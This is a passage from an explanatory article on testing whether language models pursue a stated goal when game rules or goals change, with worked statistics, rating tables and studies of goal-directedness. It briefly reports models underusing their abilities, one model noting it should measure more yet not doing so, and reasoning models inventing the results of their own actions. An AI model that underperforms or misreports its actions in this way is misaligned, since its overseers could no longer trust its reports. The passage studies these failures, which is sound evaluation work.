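| Claude Opus 4.6, medium | 1174 | 551 to 1798 | 5 | 95.7% |
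| GPT-5.4, high | 1148 | 956 to 1339 | 30 | 99.7% |
| Random player | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 201 | 112 to 289 | 214 | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 172 | −110 to 455 | 8 | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 7 | −271 to 285 | 9 | 93.4% |

The leading models play ordinary chess far better than chance, but their rating intervals are too wide to rank them. The project estimates GPT-6 Astra's rating at about 1760 on FIDE's scale, the level of a decent club player. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the models in the atomic chess experiments, also rate well above the random player when they reason.

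Without reasoning, both are rated below the random player, as is GPT-5 at minimal effort. Illegal moves are probably a large part of the reason. A second illegal move loses the game however good the other moves were, and a player whose moves are legal 91.9% of the time makes its second after about 25 moves on average. A model with a low rating may therefore still choose good legal moves, so a tester should measure default play directly on the test positions.

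A high rating doesn't show how a model plays. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that writes no reasoning, is rated 1643 over 118 games, higher than GPT-5.4 at high effort.

Older results can look much worse. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) report in the published version of *ChessArena* that none of 13 models beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, and that some lost to random play. In the November ratings, about 20 combinations of model and effort rank above Maia-1100.

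In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models available in February 2026 play 40 chess games per pair without a list of legal moves. According to Stockfish, the models were roughly level early on, and the gaps opened in the middle of the game. Illegal moves and badly formatted answers also became more common later in the game. One would expect this if models recall openings, but later positions may also be harder. Because the models kept choosing the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, the researchers ran a second series from 20 popular openings, and the ranking stayed about the same. A tester should draw conflict positions from several stages of the game.

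### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester asks a model every question once in each of 100 conflict positions in atomic chess. The model answers 98% of the rule questions correctly, lists the legal moves correctly in 95% of positions, and gives the correct next board in 90%. When it has to move, it plays the move that would be best in ordinary chess in 60% of positions.

A random player would make the old-rule move about 3 times in 100, so the model's rate of 60% shows a strong habit. The standard error of that rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of 50.4% to 69.6%. The Wilson interval, which works better for rates near 0% or 100%, runs from 50.2% to 69.1%. The model's old-rule move rate on positions of this kind is probably between about 50% and 69%.

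Quiz errors can explain only a small part of this. The model failed 2 rule questions, 5 lists and 10 boards, so it failed a test in at most 17 positions. Even if it played the old move in all 17, it passed every test and still played the old move in 43 others. The fault therefore lies mostly in working out the opponent's reply or in the choice itself.

The question about losing in one move helps to separate errors of calculation from errors of choice. In a new conversation, the tester shows the model its own move and asks whether it loses. The questions should include as many safe moves as losing ones, so that a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%. If the model identifies the loss in 55 of the 60 positions, it can detect the loss when asked about the move, but when choosing a move it doesn't check or doesn't act on what it finds. If it identifies the loss in only 10, it probably can't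 work out the consequences and falls back on the familiar move.

Other results would point elsewhere:

| Result | Rule quiz | Legal moves | Next board | Old best move | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 98% | 95% | 90% | 60 of 100 | Knows the rule, but chooses as in ordinary chess |
| Failed quiz | 45% | 95% | 40% | 60 of 100 | Has not taken in the rule |
| Failed next board | 98% | 95% | 35% | 60 of 100 | Can state the rule but not apply it |
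| Scattered choices | 98% | 95% | 90% | 4 of 100 | Can't find good moves, with no sign of recall |

If the model fails the quiz, the tester should reword the rule and start again, because the model's earlier moves are good under the rules it was following.

If the model fails only when asked for the next board, the errors in its boards can help show why. A board on which the capturing piece survives suggests that the model is still applying the ordinary rule when it calculates. If pieces appear and disappear for no reason, the model has lost track of the position and may be playing the old move only as a best guess.

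A model whose choices are scattered is easy to mistake for one that has adapted perfectly, because both would play few of the old moves. The adapted model's average Win% loss would be near zero, while the other model's would be close to the random player's.

### Changes with reasoning effort

More reasoning can help at every step, so a better final move isn't enough to tell which step was failing before. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, reasoning raised GPT-5's overall score from 44.0% to 79.3%, and the models they ran both ways gained 14.7 points on average. The tester should rerun all the step tests at each level of reasoning effort. If the next-board score rises from 50% to 90% while the old-rule move rate falls, better tracking of the pieces may explain the improvement. If the quiz scores were already high and only the old-rule move rate falls, the extra reasoning is more likely to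 be overriding a habit.

If more effort reduces the loss equally in conflict positions and in atomic positions where the ordinary best move is still good, the extra effort is probably helping with general difficulty. A much larger reduction in the conflict positions suggests that the model is rejecting familiar moves.

More reasoning effort doesn't always produce better play. In the *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* table, GPT-5.5 has a rating of 523 at low effort, 464 at medium, 378 at high and 501 at the highest setting. Each setting has only 38 to 55 games and the intervals overlap, so these differences may be noise, but they show no sign of a gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating rises from 1225 at low effort to 1587 at high, but is 1495 at the highest setting. Long reasoning can also run into time or length limits. *LLM CHESS* reports more timeouts when OpenAI's models were set to higher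 effort, and a tester who scores a timeout as a bad move will underestimate the benefit of reasoning.

### What written reasoning can show

A model's written reasoning can help identify possible causes of an error, such as a misread square. Wen and colleagues read the reasoning in GPT-5's wrong answers and found four common faults: imagined or misplaced pieces, mistakes about legality, false claims that a question had no answer, and sound analysis followed by the wrong move. The last resembles the unpropagated refutation that Co and Konuganti found in atomic chess. Wen and colleagues don't report how often each fault occurred.

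The model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of what caused the move. A model may already favour a move before it writes anything and then produce reasons for it, as Sha and colleagues suggest for tic-tac-toe, or it may use a familiar pattern without mentioning it. One check is to remove the new rule from the prompt, as Co and Konuganti did. If the moves hardly change, the rule had little influence, even if the model discussed it carefully.

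A tester could also make the reverse mistake and conclude that a model ignores explosions because it never writes about them. If the model still avoids every losing capture, its moves are better evidence than what its text leaves out. When the text and the moves disagree, the tester should rely on how the moves change across versions of the prompt.

### How many positions and repeats

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many positions. For an old-rule move rate near 60%, the margin is about 19 percentage points with 25 positions, 10 with 100 and 5 with 400. The 30 games per model in *LLM CHESS* were enough to separate a model that always wins from one that never does, but a model that won half of its 30 games could have a true win rate between about 33% and 67%.

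To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60% and 45%, a tester needs about 170 positions in each group, or usually fewer if both groups use the same positions. Rule quizzes also need enough questions, because a model that makes no mistakes in 20 questions could still have an error rate of up to about 14%.

Asking the same question several times is a poor substitute for more positions. If the answers to one position tend to agree, each repeat adds little. With *n* positions and *m* repeats, the effective number of independent answers is roughly

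*n* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* measures how strongly repeated answers to the same position agree, from 0 (no more than answers to different positions) to 1 (always the same). With 100 positions, 5 repeats and *r* = 0.5, the 500 answers are worth about 167. Treating them as 500 would make the interval much too narrow. The tester can avoid this by averaging the repeats within each position first and then calculating the interval across positions. Several positions from the same game have the same problem, so it is safer to take one from each.

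Repeating each position shows whether the model's errors depend on the position. Across 100 positions, an old-rule move rate of 60% could mean that the model always plays the old move in 60 positions and never in the other 40, or that it plays it about 60% of the time in every position. In the first case, the tester can look for what the 60 positions have in common. In the second, the model seems to waver between two moves wherever the rules conflict. Five repeats per position are enough to tell these extremes apart. A reasonable first experiment would use 100 to 200 conflict positions with five repeats each, and a few different wordings of the rule across the repeats so that the result doesn't depend on one prompt.

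## What a drop in play shows about goals

Suppose a tester has ruled out added difficulty and misunderstanding, and the model still plays the old best move. It is tempting to conclude that the model was never trying to win. The argument goes like this:

1. The training text supplies good moves for the default game.
2. The change turns those moves into mistakes.
3. A player pursuing the stated goal would stop playing them.
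4. The model keeps playing them.
5. So the model was not pursuing the stated goal.

The claim about the training text is safe for chess and tic-tac-toe. The conclusion follows from steps 3 and 4 alone, but the claim explains why the model makes this particular mistake.

A solver can check whether the change turns the old moves into mistakes. A better move must also be available. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze where the cheese has become a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Wandering at random then looks the same as heading for the hole. Similarly, play in a position that is lost whatever the player does gives no evidence about the player's goal.

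A model may keep playing the old moves in some positions but not others. If its old-rule move rate is 60%, it avoided the old move in the other 40% of positions, so the argument can show at most that it did not pursue the stated goal in some of its choices.

The weakest step is the claim that a player pursuing the goal would switch moves. Such a player would also have to think to check the old move and see that it now loses.

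### The model may lack the ability

A player who badly wants to win at atomic chess but can't work out the explosions will still lose. The best way to rule out a lack of ability is to measure the ability separately, or to find a case where it is hardly in doubt.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an experiment in which Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025, walk through mazes drawn in text. In one maze, a door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time. They then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key.

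Removing the door made the task easier, so a lack of ability is a poor explanation for the model's detours to the key. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, which may have suggested that the key was worth having. The model was clearly also heading for the goal, since it nearly always got there. In the five-step argument, habit and goal pursuit are alternatives, but this model seems to have shown both in the same walk.

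In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts, although a player with no interest in keys would presumably take each route about half the time. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without. Arghal and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the key, but with about 100 attempts of each kind, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

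### Measuring how much of its ability a model uses

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues turn the reply about ability into a calculation. They measure the skills a task needs one at a time, predict how well the model would do if it used them fully, and compare this with what it does:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (predicted score − random score)

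A value of 1 means the model used all its ability, even if it did the task badly. A value of 0 means it did no better than chance. A value above 1 means the testers underestimated its abilities.

The tasks involve toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In the simplest one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure any block any number of times, but each measurement is off by about 10% of the height, so a careful model would measure several times and take an average.

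Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. A random pair gives a tower of 16 cm on average, and the best pair gives 18 cm. If a model with its usual measuring errors is predicted to reach 17.8 cm on average but actually reaches 17.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over a random pair instead of the predicted 1.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. To find the predicted height, the researchers recorded each model's errors when it only had to estimate one block's height. A simulation then added errors of that size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that looked tallest.

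| Task | What the model has to do | Skills measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, and name the answer | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, while some actions go wrong at random and irrelevant text appears | The same, and building a given arrangement |
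| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All of the above |

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. They ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks (three, four or five). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Both scored close to 1 on the plan-and-execute task, although neither did it perfectly. No model clearly reached 1 on the two tasks that required measuring, but these two models came close enough that the gap could be due to chance.

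The models fell short on effort mostly when measuring the blocks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the metric reflects something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well below the predicted height.

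A low score can still reflect a missing ability, because a model may have every skill a task needs and not see how to combine them. Everitt and colleagues found that the models usually had the right overall approach, but on three of the tasks all of them needed a nudge before they reliably considered arrangements other than their first. A developer may also have trained a model to answer briefly, a goal that competes with measuring carefully. The researchers could not systematically test reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions, so the findings don't cover the kind of model that usually plays altered games best.

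### Applying the measure to an altered game

For atomic chess, a tester could take 100 conflict positions and count how often the model plays an acceptable move. To predict the score, the tester first asks the model which moves it would consider, then asks it to rate the position after each one, using a new conversation for each move. The predicted score is what the model would get if it always chose the move with the highest rating. The tester repeats all of this under ordinary rules.

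These invented results show how the calculation separates ability from its use:

| | Ordinary rules | Atomic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 20% | 30% |
| Predicted from the model's own ratings | 90% | 80% |
| The model's actual moves | 86% | 45% |
| Goal-directedness | 0.94 | 0.30 |

The model's ability is only slightly lower under atomic rules, but it plays far worse. It could have reached 80% by acting on its own ratings. If the ratings had predicted only 48%, its goal-directedness would have been 0.83, and nearly all of the drop would have come from poor judgement of atomic positions.

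The model needs to list its own candidate moves before rating them. If the tester supplied every legal move, the prediction would include moves the model never considers when it plays, and would overstate its ability. Even when the model lists its own candidates, it may examine a move more closely when asked about it alone than it does during play.

The measure doesn't show why the ability goes unused. A high rate of moves that follow the old rules would suggest habit, though haste could contribute, since a player in a hurry tends to fall back on familiar moves.

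### The model may be pursuing the old goal

A model playing atomic chess that chooses the move that would be best in ordinary chess may have recalled that move, or it may have worked out how to win an ordinary game. In the second case, it is playing competently toward the wrong goal. Either way, it did not pursue the stated goal, but it does not follow that the model has no goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard note that it is hard to tell whether someone wants to win a tennis match or to win it by a certain margin, because both goals lead to much the same strokes. The same problem arises in ordinary chess, where "win the game", "play what strong players play" and "play the engine's move" call for the same move in many positions. In an altered game, some of these goals call for different moves, while others still call for the same one. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness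 objectively, and that any score only reflects how well a formal model fits the system it describes.

A tester can accept much of this and still compare particular goals. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss MacDermott and colleagues' definition, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it pursues that goal predicts its behaviour. Suppose that, in the invented atomic example, the model plays the best ordinary chess move in 50 of 100 positions, compared with about 3 for a random player. It plays an acceptable atomic chess move in 45, compared with 30 for a random player. Assuming that the model is playing ordinary chess then predicts its moves much better than assuming that it is playing atomic chess.

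That comparison doesn't show whether a model is recalling ordinary chess or calculating it. Testing it on unfamiliar boards, such as the scattered positions of Pleiss and colleagues, would help. If the model finds the ordinary best move on these boards about as often when told the atomic rules as when told the ordinary ones, and well above chance, it is probably calculating but pursuing the wrong goal. If it keeps choosing the ordinary best move under atomic rules only on familiar boards, recall is more likely.

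A model may also learn a goal from its examples and ignore the one in the prompt. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024), researchers trained small language models on chess problems, each with a sentence telling the model that it was a grandmaster and that checkmate was its goal. Leaving the sentence out did not change the result, and the researchers concluded that the model had learned the objective from the game data. But a sentence that appears in every example gives no information about which move is best, so training did not push the model to use it. The test would be more revealing if half of the examples had a different goal and different best moves.

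### Strong chess players also miss better moves

The Einstellung effect, in which a familiar idea keeps someone from seeing a better one, shows that people can persist in a habit while trying hard to win. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) measured it in chess players in *Inflexibility of experts*.

In their first experiment, strong players had unlimited time to find the shortest way to win from a position. One solution was a five-move smothered mate, a famous pattern in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. A less familiar mate took only three moves. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second position.

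| Players | Number | Found the shorter mate with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100% | Not needed |
| International masters | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (rated 1800–2000) | 8 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B (rated 1600–1800) | 8 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (rated 1400–1600) | 8 | Not tested | 0% |

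When the familiar smothered mate was on the board, masters did about as well as players rated some 600 points lower did when it was absent. Every player noticed this mate first and then looked for a shorter one. Those who failed to find one searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically 7 to 10 seconds, so Bilalić and colleagues rule out a lack of motivation.

A second experiment used more ordinary positions and asked for the best move. International masters and grandmasters found it 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. Everyone who missed a move found it once the familiar alternative was removed. In the third experiment, twelve specialists in one opening correctly rejected a standard plan because of a detail in the position. They then faced a similar position with the same detail, where other small changes made the plan good. Four of the five grandmasters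 saw this, and none of the seven other players did. The groups were small, but the better players were consistently less prone to the effect.

Chess players may not notice that a solution they have found is keeping them from seeing a better one. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008) reports an eye-tracking study of candidate masters. The players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes stayed on the squares of the one they had found. A model that writes "let me consider alternatives" may likewise consider very few.

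So a player can repeat a familiar move despite wanting to win and being able to find a better one. This is a serious objection to the claim that anyone pursuing the goal would switch, but the familiar move in these experiments was still good, whereas in a conflict position it loses. In a later eye-tracking experiment where the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. A model that often plays a move that loses at once is therefore doing something that strong players rarely do in their own game.

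Experiments with changed rules are closer to the models' situation. Bilalić and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge. Experts still played better than novices, but deep changes to the rules disrupted the experts' play more than the novices'. Bilalić and colleagues object that a game with new rules is a new game, in which bridge experts are no longer experts. The same objection applies to testing a model on atomic chess.

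The position with the moved bishop suggests a control for models. For each conflict position, the tester makes a second one in which a small change rules out the familiar move but keeps the same best move under the new rules. If a model finds the best move in 30% of the conflict positions and 75% of the matching ones, it had the ability but the familiar move interfered. If it finds 30% in both, the familiar move was probably not the cause of its errors. The tester also needs to check that the second position is no easier in other ways, since removing a tempting move leaves fewer moves to choose from.

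### When the model does adapt

Good play in an altered game also doesn't prove that the model is pursuing the game's goal, because the model might already know the variant, as with documented games like atomic chess.

A model can also avoid the most obvious mistakes by following a simple rule, without looking ahead. In reversed tic-tac-toe, "never complete your own line" rules out the old winning move but not the losing block. Even a model that follows a game's rules may choose poor moves. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) tested six models on positions from Ludo, a dice game in which players race their pieces around a board. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku both followed the rules almost perfectly but adopted opposite strategies.

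Imitation is harder to rule out. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a chess model that learned from the games of strong players. Without any prompt, its top move matched the player's move 54.7% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a random legal move. Such a model plays well because strong players do, and it will look adaptable in any variant where their usual moves remain good. A tester could look for positions in which most masters chose a move that a chess engine rates as a clear mistake. A model that imitates strong play should repeat the mistake more often than one that works out how to win.

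### Changing only the goal

Animal researchers have long tested for goal-directed behaviour by changing only the value of an outcome. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with an injection that makes the rat ill. The rat's behaviour was goal-directed if it stops pressing and a habit if it continues. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that moderate training tends to produce goal-directed behaviour and extensive training tends to produce habits. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) uses a broader criterion that also counts behaviour as goal-directed if it changes when an action starts to lead to a different outcome. In a game, a new rule corresponds to changing what an action leads to, and a new goal corresponds to making the food unattractive.

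The tester gives a language model the same position, rules and opponent each time and changes only the goal in the prompt, which is to win, draw or lose as quickly as possible. The tic-tac-toe position with X on cells 1 and 2 and O on cells 4 and 5 works well because X's next move can lead to a win (cell 3), a draw (cell 6) or a loss (cells 7, 8 and 9) under the usual rules and against an opponent who plays to win.

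| What the model is doing | Told to win | Told to draw | Told to lose quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing the stated goal | 3 | 6 | 7, 8 or 9 |
| Recalling the familiar move, or always playing to win | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Avoiding the usual move when the goal is unusual | 3 | Any cell but 3 | Any cell but 3 |
| Choosing at random | Any cell | Any cell | Any cell |

Drawing is the most informative goal. A model that only avoids the usual move would succeed 75% of the time when told to lose but only 25% of the time when told to draw, because a draw requires avoiding both a win and a loss. Telling whether a model is recalling the winning move or always trying to win would still require unfamiliar positions.

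In some chess positions, the way to get a draw is to make a move that looks absurd. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a chess program that Claude Opus 5 wrote and revised. Claude changed the program so that, when it was at least two and a half pawns behind, it scored a draw like a position in which it was ahead. In a later game the program, playing Black, was more than six pawns behind and gave away its queen. White's king took the queen, which left Black with no legal move but not in check, so the game was a draw by stalemate. A player told to lose should avoid this move, and a player told to win would make it only to escape defeat. The example shows what playing for a draw looks like, but the program chose the move, using the value for a draw that Claude had written into it.

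No published experiment seems to have compared these three goals in general language models. The nearest test of actual play comes from *CHSM8*, whose developers asked the model to "play badly on purpose" and to play like someone rated 800, with 300 games against Stockfish for each request. Neither request measurably changed its strength, which the developers attribute to training data in which no description ever accompanied weak play. *UniMaia* learned from prompts that specify player strength, and its developers report that prompts can steer how strongly it plays. In chess models of this kind, a stated goal seems to matter only if training linked such statements to different moves. General models have read about bad moves and deliberate losses, so they may respond differently.

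Alam's test of finished boards involves no play, but its control conditions help in designing a test of play. When Alam gave the boards as text without images, a gap of about ten points remained between the usual and reversed rules, so errors in reading the images can't explain all of it. But the gap almost disappeared when the models could reason in writing and the prompt used the invented tags instead of "winner" and "loser". The models then scored 84.8% under the usual rule and 84.1% under the reversed one. Alam named the failure "semantic fixation" after the Einstellung effect.

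A tester could therefore describe the final board instead of using the words "win" and "lose". The prompt could ask the model to finish with three X's in a row, to fill the board without any row of three, or to let O complete a row as soon as possible. If a model succeeds with these descriptions but not with "try to lose", it can work towards an unusual goal but has trouble with the word "lose".

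The tester also needs to know how much the moves change when the goal stays the same. According to *LUDOBENCH*, Qwen-Plus changed its decision 33% of the time on identical boards when the prompt mentioned an earlier conflict between the players. Such a model could appear to respond to a new goal when it was only reacting to the new wording. Testing several wordings of each goal would give a baseline. If two wordings of "win" lead to different moves in 15% of positions, and "win" and "draw" lead to different moves in 20%, the goal itself has had little effect.

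Passing the test would not prove that a model looks ahead. *Predictive representations* makes this point about the rats. An animal that has learned which outcome each action leads to can attach the new, lower value to an outcome and stop taking the action that leads to it, without planning. A language model that has learned which moves usually lose could likewise lose on purpose by choosing them. It would be choosing moves for the stated goal, but only on boards similar enough to those it has seen.
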